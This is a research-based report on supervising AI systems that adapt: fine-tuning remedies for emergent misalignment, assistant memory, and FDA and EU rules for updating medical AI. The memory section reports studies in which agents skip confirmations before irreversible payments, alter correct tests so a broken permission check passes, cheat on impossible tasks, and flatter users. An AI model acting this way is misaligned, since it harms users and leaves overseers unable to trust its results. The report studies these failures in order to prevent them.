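Mixing chosen good examples into the training data worked better than penalizing distance from the original model. It reduced general misalignment by 94 percent on average across the four fields that Kaczér and colleagues tested, and it hardly affected what the model learned about Faroese. But harmful training still worked within its own field, so a model trained on bad medical advice still gave it about half the time. The researchers had also removed refusals from the added examples, because refusals tended to make general answers incoherent. A company that wants to protect refusals may have to put some back and accept less coherent answers.

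Kaczér and colleagues also tried adding an "evil" signal to the model's internal activity while it trained, so that training would be less likely to build the trait into its weights, and removing the signal afterwards. This reduced general misalignment by 97 percent and even raised the Faroese score to 48.8 percent. The method failed badly when a model learned mathematics by reward, with accuracy of at best 66 percent, compared with 91 percent in ordinary training.

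Another approach limits which weights can change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes an earlier method that freezes a group of middle layers that the model uses to distinguish malicious requests from others. This largely preserved refusals that full fine-tuning would have destroyed. Guo and colleagues, however, found the main damage in the final layers. Both findings could be right if the middle layers recognise a dangerous request and the final ones determine the response, but then fine-tuning could still alter part of the safeguard when only the middle layers are frozen.

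These are some of the measured effects. They come from different experiments, so the rows don't show which remedy is best:

| Remedy | Effect on safety | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5% chosen examples during training | General misalignment down 94% on average | Faroese score 40.3% instead of 41.6% |
| Train only a small module, with 5,000 harmless examples | Unsafe answers 45% instead of 71% | General knowledge down 3 points instead of 41 |
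| Repair with 50 safety examples after those 5,000 | Unsafe answers down to 0% | Little change in most tests, but a loss of 11 points on one reading test in one of four cases |

The small module has another advantage, which is that a supervisor can remove it. LoRA keeps the original table of weights, W, and adds the product of two much thinner tables, A and B, multiplied by a scaling number s:

W′ = W + s × B × A

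For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are 32 numbers wide, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Setting s to zero restores the original layer exactly. Kaczér and colleagues switched the module off this way during training to compare the adapted model with the original.

The insurer can fully undo the fine-tuning by removing the module, which is simple as long as the module is kept separate. Some companies may merge it into the model's weights for convenience, and they then need a saved copy of the original model or of the module to undo the change. Removing the module doesn't repair anything outside the model, such as the result of a customer acting on a bad answer.

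A removable module can still be unsafe while it is in use. Kaczér, Rao and Zhang, each working with colleagues, produced emergent misalignment with LoRA modules, and the table's 45 percent figure for unsafe answers also came from a LoRA module. The insurer still has to notice the problem before it can switch the module off.

Switching the module off would also lose everything it had learned, so a manager might hesitate to do it over a fault that few customers had seen. Using separate modules for separate jobs would reduce the loss, since the insurer could withdraw the one that writes letters and keep the one that finds policy clauses.

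## A chat assistant that remembers its user

A chat assistant can adapt to a student without changing its weights. Its software saves notes about her and adds some of them to the model's input with her next question. The student is the user, and the company that runs the assistant is the supervisor because it can retrain the model, change how the memory works, or withdraw the model.

### How a memory reaches the model

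*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's reply as depending on the new message, x, and on r(x, ℓ), which is whatever the memory software retrieves for that message after ℓ earlier interactions. For an assistant without a memory, r is always empty. Stored notes affect the reply only through r, so deleting a note removes it from every later reply, much as the insurer could switch off a separate module of weights.

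Memory designs differ in what they store and how they retrieve it. Some keep past conversations word for word, while others have a model condense them into notes or a profile. Many retrieve stored items that are similar in meaning to the new message, and some retrieve only the most recent items. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer, keeps its memory in plain text files, so the user can open and correct them.

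Commercial chatbots are harder to inspect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that it is unclear how these products extract details from past conversations and present them to the model. Even a student who can delete notes may not know which ones influenced an answer, and the company decides how much of this process she sees.

### Agreement and independent judgement

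An assistant that knows its user well may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, separate warmth from judgement, since a model can be gentle about someone's feelings and still tell her she is wrong.

They had GPT-4o write 500 fictional user profiles from randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality. Nine models then answered the same prompts with and without a profile, and another model chose which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. If the profiles made no difference, the personalised answer would win about half of the comparisons. These are averages over the nine models:

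| Task | Personalised answer validated feelings more | Personalised answer hedged more | Effect on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | More accepting of the user's view of her problem in 27% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 68% | More accepting of the user's view of her problem in 51% |
| Debate | Not measured | Not measured | More open to the user's position in 70% |

When models had a profile of the user, they gave warmer advice but also questioned her view of her problem more often. In debates, they became more open to her position. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose a problem, while a model acting as a peer uses them to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but the tasks differed in more than the model's role. The percentages also show how often one answer was warmer or more open, not by how much, so they could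 reflect many small differences. On factual questions, the profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy.

Kelley and Riedl also wrote scenarios in which a person's immediate preference conflicts with her long-term goal, such as loving extreme workouts but needing to avoid injury. One model, Qwen3 235B, had to defend the goal through ten rounds of objections from a second model. Giving Qwen3 the objector's profile did not significantly change how often it gave way. It gave way significantly more often when the objections drew on invented personal experience, and the same happened in debates. An assistant's stored profile of its user is closer to the profile given to Qwen3 than to the personal objections, so a user who argues from her own life may sway a model whether or not it remembers her.

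Jain and colleagues, who work at MIT and Penn State, studied real conversations. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask, which came to 90 questions each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, choosing cases in which the forum's members had blamed the person asking. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that she had done something wrong. The last two columns give changes in percentage points:

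| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations they came from, yet in three models they had a much larger effect. One likely reason is that the researchers paired each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. Kelley and Riedl took dilemmas from the same forum, gave no such instruction, and found no consistent change in how models assigned blame. The two studies used different models and measures, so comparing them doesn't show whether the instruction caused the larger effect. A company could test this on its own product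 by keeping the profile and removing the instruction.

Some of the increase in sycophancy did not depend on the user. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' conversations with unrelated machine-written ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 to 15 points in three models.

They also had two models explain political issues, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving a model access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, she rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to her views on a four-point scale than when it had not inferred them at all.

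### Harmless notes and unsafe actions

Memory can also stop an agent from asking before it acts. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor programming chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied that the model didn't need to keep asking, and the model wrote a note for future sessions. It then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which it should have asked the user or run a check before doing something irreversible. One agent with such a note sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

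They ran similar tests with notes from other harmless requests. All the models below are versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| What the user had originally wanted | What the model did later | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer confirmation questions | Acted unsafely (Sonnet 4.6) | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| Fewer confirmation questions | Acted unsafely (Opus 4.7) | Under 1% | 35–58% |
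| Kindness after a painful event | Preferred the user's weaker poem (Sonnet 4.6) | 21% | 55% |
| Stricter feedback | Found faults in sound arguments (Opus 4.7) | About 1% | 60% |
| Repairs to outdated software tests | Cheated on impossible programming tasks (Opus 4.8) | 29% | 74% |

These agents had turned a remark about one chore into a general rule, such as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". They had learned nothing about payments, whereas the robot in the off-switch game stopped asking once it had learned enough about its customer.

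Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. A model may write a note that is broader than what the user meant. According to an automated rating, 93 percent of 599 notes were too broad in this way. A model may also apply a memory too broadly when reading it. Even when given complete raw transcripts of the original chore, the same two models took unsafe actions in 10 to 60 percent of cases.

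The notes about software tests are the most worrying for a supervisor, because engineers rely on tests to find faults. The models had learned, correctly, to update tests that were out of date. Later they came across correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Without memory, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 3 percent of cases. With its notes, it did so in 82 percent, and anyone who checked the results afterwards would have seen the test pass.

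Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, in scenarios they had designed to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would see such failures. The effect of memory also varied, and Fable 5, the strongest Claude model they tested, cheated on 18 percent of the impossible tasks without memory and 19 percent with it.

A single note was enough in many of these tests, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the risk also grows as memory accumulates. They simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 harmless messages. After every 200 messages, they gave each assistant the same 40 requests. They counted a failure only if it involved something the assistant had stored and did not occur without the memory. For example, the medical assistant might include one patient's details in a reply to another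 patient.

By this measure, designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent, while one that retrieved only recent messages often stayed between 10 and 20 percent. These rates are inflated because the researchers picked requests that had caused trouble in a trial run, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Comparing against an assistant with no memory was essential. On a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company, even that assistant failed more often over time because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

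Memories of ordinary personal details can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on harmful requests, with and without memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of requests without memories and 24.5 to 29.3 percent with them, depending on the memory software. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9 percent to as much as 30.9 percent. The increase was concentrated in requests whose subject matched the memories. In one case, a model with a memory of its user's hiking interpreted a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

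Personal memories can also lead an assistant to neglect better evidence. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends coffee for a migraine because its user once found that coffee helped, and gives too little weight to general medical guidance.

### Influence over the person who gives corrections

The student helps to correct the assistant even though she is not its supervisor, because companies learn about faults partly from users' ratings and complaints. If the assistant changes what she thinks of it, it also changes the evidence the company acts on. Armstrong's valet could sway his employer because he knew the man's weaknesses, and an assistant with a memory can collect that kind of knowledge about each of its users.

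This could happen without any plan to manipulate anyone. Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, argue that personalisation will almost inevitably produce sycophancy if developers train models on signals such as a thumbs up or continued use, because agreeing with people earns approval more reliably than correcting them. They compare this to recommendation systems on social media, which can create echo chambers although nobody designed them to. Theirs is a position paper that argues from incentives and reports no new measurements.

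Other researchers have shown separately that models can infer what a person is like and that they can adjust their answers to suit her. In the MIT and Penn State study, GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71 percent of the students somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. Kelley and Riedl found that models in debates were more open to a user's position if her profile suggested that she liked validation.

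There is less evidence about how this affects the user. Kelley and Riedl cite earlier work in which sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a quarrel. Jain and colleagues didn't measure whether their participants' beliefs changed. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who let a model think for them over a long period may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape, but this is not a research result. None of these studies measured whether users become more forgiving of an assistant's faults once it remembers information about them, which is what a supervisor would most need to know.

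### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users who are fond of a model can also make it harder to replace. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new model's answers were shorter and less engaging, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back later the same week, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026). Only paying subscribers regained access to it.

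OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, along with several other models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. ARY News estimated that about 800,000 users were affected, but this figure is rough because it applies a daily share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

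The protests were large for such a small share of users. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays reporting by Wired, describes a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, threats to cancel subscriptions and letters to OpenAI's investors. The campaign was still going eight months later, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By then OpenAI was about to close the earliest version of GPT-4o that developers could still use, and one campaigner had proposed that the company publish the model's weights.

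It is hard to tell how much of this attachment came from adaptation to individuals. National Herald reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first protest. More than a third of the users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. People usually become companions through a shared history, which suggests that adaptation mattered.

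Most of the other evidence points to the model's general manner. Saved memories sit outside the weights, so a company can keep them when it replaces the model. Users complained mainly that the newer models were less empathetic. Critics also rejected a version of GPT-4o that remained available to developers, because they found its conversation shallower than the version they preferred. The campaigner who wanted the weights would recover the model's manner, but not anyone's saved memories.

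In a fairer test, new users with no stored history would compare the old and new models without knowing which was which. If they preferred GPT-4o as strongly as its long-standing users did, adaptation would explain little of the attachment. Habit probably matters too. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI announced the model's retirement in November 2026, users again called the change painful and the replacement inferior.

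OpenAI always had the power to withdraw GPT-4o, but users got its first attempt reversed within a week, and the second came six months later. Experts had worried that the model's friendliness amounted to sycophancy. If they were right, users may have defended the model because of the fault that most needed correcting. But OpenAI gave low use as its reason for the withdrawal, so the case is better evidence that popular models are hard to replace than that flattery protected this one.

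### Making memory visible, portable and limited

Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots display the user's profile at the top of the conversation, show which details they used in each answer, and let her turn personalisation down. This would help her catch plain mistakes, but it would help less with a note that she doesn't want confirmation questions, because she might remember saying so and approve it. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so reading the notes can't replace testing what the agent does with them.

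Notes could at least record the situation in which the user gave an instruction. "Don't ask before deleting old files in this project" is safer than "don't ask", provided the agent keeps to the condition. The results with raw transcripts suggest that it often won't, so the software also has to check whether a memory applies when retrieving it.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97 percent of the failures at the medical practice and 98 percent at the registrar. But judging by its published scores, roughly half of its warnings at the practice and 60 percent at the registrar were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but it would be more of a nuisance if a person had to review each warning.

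Portable profiles address a different problem, the difficulty of switching assistants. Tolety and colleagues describe personalisation as a "moat" that keeps customers from leaving, because a rival's assistant would have to learn about them again. If the student could take the assistant's notes about her to a rival, she would lose less by switching, and the company would have more reason to respond to her complaints. The notes wouldn't reproduce the old model's manner, so they might not have satisfied GPT-4o's admirers. They could also affect a new model differently. Profiles that Jain and colleagues built from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini greatly increased sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. A company that accepts imported profiles would need to test them with its own model.

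Companies can also let users adjust an assistant's style but not its safeguards. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT users can now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and Tolety and colleagues note that OpenAI wants to allow customisation while enforcing limits against abuse. Anthropic's constitution doesn't require Claude to do whatever a user says. Under rules like these, a stored note should carry no more authority than the person whose words it records. For example, an office worker can tell an agent to stop asking about her own files, but she can't waive a check that her employer requires on payments.

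Style and substance are hard to separate, though. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, users asked for a kinder tone, yet four of the five Claude models missed significantly more errors in users' mathematics when given notes of those requests. A company that offers a warmth setting should check that its assistant finds the same errors at every level of warmth. For payments, the company can put the safeguard outside the model, as the insurer could with its filter. The payment software can require the account holder to confirm every new recipient, whatever the agent has written in its notes.

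## Medical software that may change after approval

The insurer in the Faroe Islands could fine-tune its assistant whenever it liked. But a company that sells diagnostic software to American hospitals generally needs permission from the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

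Software that never changes can fit a hospital badly. Suppose a program reads chest scans, flags 90 percent of patients who have a certain lung disease and correctly clears 90 percent of those who don't. At the hospital that helped test it, 20 percent of scanned patients have the disease, and about 69 percent of the program's warnings are right. At a second hospital, only 2 percent have it. Out of 1,000 patients there, the program flags 18 of the 20 who have the disease and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only about 16 percent of its warnings are right, so doctors might start to ignore them.

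The manufacturer could retrain the program on the second hospital's patients so that it flags only the clearer cases. If it then flagged 75 percent of patients with the disease and cleared 98 percent of the others, about 43 percent of its warnings would be right. But it would miss the disease in five of every 1,000 patients instead of two. That change may or may not be worthwhile, and the FDA would not have reviewed it. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

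Here the hospital is the user, and the manufacturer and the FDA share the supervisor's powers. The manufacturer can retrain the software, and the FDA decides which changes the manufacturer may sell.

### Approving a change in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to authorise future changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes later without a new application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of FDA's guidance of the same title from December 2024. The 2024 text describes three parts, which the 2025 version keeps:

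1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It explains whether people or the software itself will make the change, how often, and whether it will apply to every device or only to some.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and tell users about it. It fixes the scores that the new version must reach.
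3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the device without them.

The manufacturer must keep its test data away from the people developing the model, and that data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a new version misses its target, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

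A plan can't cover a new intended use. Changing the plan itself will generally need a new submission, and so will most planned changes that the manufacturer makes in an unplanned way. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August version, also stress that the manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
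|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection within an agreed margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software | Smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
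| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the FDA's patient monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability better and discovers that it can now predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer can't market the device for prediction without a new submission. If the predictions are good, patients miss out on the benefit while they wait. But the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether they are good.

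If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction.

### A lung program that has used its plan

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised a plan for changing it along with the original device, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The manufacturer could retrain the diagnostic model, but the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The new version also had to be non-inferior to the previous one in each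 subgroup of patients, meaning that any loss in performance had to stay within a set margin.

Reusing the original targets prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates for patients as a whole. If a manufacturer could instead release any version at most 2 points worse than the one before, sensitivity could fall by 20 points over ten updates, even though every update passed. Losses could still add up in a subgroup whose results the manufacturer compares only with the previous version, if later updates followed the same rule. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one, which would expose such losses. Comparing with the original serves roughly the same purpose as limiting total distance from the starting point in the trained models described earlier.

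Other plans let manufacturers make broad changes. Beacon Biosignals sells SleepStageML, which identifies stages of sleep from recordings of brain activity. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Beacon's plan lets it change the machine learning model, how the software prepares the signal and processes the results, and how it checks signal quality. That covers most of what the software does, so the tests have to provide nearly all of the protection. Apple's plan for its irregular heart rhythm feature similarly combines a "region of potential changes" with tests that compare the changed software with the version the FDA had already cleared.

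### Going back to an earlier version

If an update turns out badly, the simplest correction is to reinstall the old version. The FDA only asks manufacturers to consider, among many other questions, whether they will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable". This seems too weak for software that changes often. A manufacturer that has kept every version can return to an earlier one within hours. Without a saved version, it may need to retrain the program while hospitals go without it or keep using the faulty one.

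Most devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan on this route only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes. This requirement also helps, because the manufacturer can't rely on the plan to repair an inadequate device later.

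The U.S. Code also allows only the version from before the planned changes to serve as a predicate, the device that a new product is compared with. Otherwise, a company could let its device change gradually under the plan and then compare its next product with the changed version. Under the FDA's guidance, a changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

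An old version may still work poorly when restored. If a hospital has bought new scanners since the last update, the old version may never have processed images like theirs. Rolling back also does not help patients whom the faulty version has already misdiagnosed. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will run earlier patients' data through an updated model and report clinically significant differences, and it would make sense to do the same after a rollback.

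### A different version for each hospital

The FDA distinguishes global changes, which apply to every device, from local ones, which vary by hospital or even by patient. A plan with local changes should explain which local conditions justify them. In the ventilator example, the software recommends settings for a breathing machine, and the manufacturer retrains it to suit patients with a particular condition at different sites. The manufacturer checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and harmful events, installs the new version only at the sites concerned, and updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience.

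A small hospital may have too few patients for a convincing test. Suppose the second hospital in the lung example sees two patients with the disease each month, and after a year its version has detected 22 of 24. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 99 percent, so the test can't show whether the local version is much better or much worse than the one the FDA reviewed. Adding patients from other hospitals would make the estimate more precise, but it would then reflect how well the program works elsewhere.

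Drift in performance is even harder to notice, and it can happen without any change to the software if the patients or scanners change. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent. The second hospital would miss one extra patient every five months, which its doctors probably wouldn't notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need to check about 70 patients known to have the disease, which would take nearly three years. If 50 similar hospitals used the same version and its sensitivity fell at all of them, their combined records would be enough to detect the fall within a month.

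Monitoring 50 versions separately would also produce two or three false alarms in each round of checks. Someone would have to investigate each one, so a manufacturer that had promised every hospital its own version might need a much larger safety department than one with a single version.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture gradual decline in performance because such decline isn't a reportable event. *AEGIS* also criticizes current rules for providing no systematic response when performance drifts. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they make planned changes, and asks how they will respond to unexpected deficiencies, but this leaves much of the checking to the company that sells the device.

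Recalls are also harder when hospitals have different versions of a device. If they all have the same version, the manufacturer can recall it everywhere, but with 50 versions it first has to find out which ones share the fault, and it may not be able to send the same repair to all of them. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty were associated with 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

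Uniform software is also risky, though, because one bad update can harm patients at all 50 hospitals at once. A manufacturer could also use one model everywhere and let each hospital adjust only the warning threshold, within limits set in advance. In the lung example, this might provide most of the benefit of retraining, and engineers could still use data from every hospital to look for faults in the shared model. The FDA recommends limits like these for changes that the software makes automatically. Engineers can't tell from thresholds or performance scores whether the model would still respond to retraining, so a device that learned for years might also need the correction tests described earlier.

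Even global updates can leave hospitals with different versions. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users can read the new labelling before an update and refuse to install it. A hospital that can refuse is better protected from a bad update, but the manufacturer then has to support and monitor the old version too.

### Systems that keep learning under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first one. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be, so a phrase such as "periodic retraining to improve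 accuracy" might be enough, or an assessor might demand the kind of targets and test methods that the FDA expects.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also points out that the EU's separate law on medical devices has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". A manufacturer may have to satisfy both laws, which could treat the same update differently. The paper calls the FDA's scheme the most developed reference point outside Europe.

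Article 15 of the Act covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Providers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased results will influence the data the system later uses. Suppose the second hospital gives a confirming test only to patients whom the lung program flags. In every 1,000 patients, the two that the program misses are then recorded as healthy. If the manufacturer retrains the program on these records, the program will learn to clear similar patients. Its measured detection rate will also be 100 percent instead of 90, because the records list the patients it missed as healthy. The two factory robots had much the same problem once they stopped asking their supervisor.

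The hospital could break the loop by testing a random sample of patients who weren't flagged. But only two in 884 of them have the disease, so finding one missed patient would take about 440 tests on average. For a mild disease, that many tests may cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. This protects a doctor's power to overrule the program about one patient. The rules on modifications are also needed to protect a regulator's power over the product, because a doctor who can reject any individual warning still can't tell from a few patients that the program has been getting worse for a year.

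These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. European regulators therefore have little experience of how assessors treat changes defined in advance.

### How many devices have a plan

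Few American manufacturers have asked for a plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7 percent (28 of 168 devices). The two studies selected their devices differently, so the share depends heavily on what researchers count as an AI device.

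These counts come from researchers using FDA records. Anyone can now search the FDA's database of 510(k) devices for those with a plan, according to Emergo by UL, but the database covers only one route to market and the results include devices without AI. A search described in JD Supra's *Streamlining Device Changes with Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs)* found 67 devices of any kind with an authorised plan. None of these figures shows how many manufacturers have changed a device under a plan, as Fibresolve's manufacturer did.

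Hospitals can't always find out much about the plans that exist. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study publicly covered all four elements examined: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told about updates. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70 percent relied at least partly on new labelling or instructions, and only 30 percent used direct correspondence. A busy radiology department could easily miss a change that appeared only in a revised manual.

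Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and think manufacturers face barriers nobody has identified yet. One may be the work involved. According to JD Supra, a manufacturer has to develop precise changes and tests in advance and coordinate several teams, which may not be worthwhile for a company that expects to update its product only once or twice.

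The scheme is also cautious in practice. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that an authorised plan doesn't give software blanket permission to learn by itself. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself continuously, but acknowledges that they are more complex and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with it first. *AEGIS* reports that manufacturers still generally lock their devices after authorisation. The difficulty of supervising many local versions is therefore mostly a forecast, though it follows from simple arithmetic about how few patients each hospital sees.
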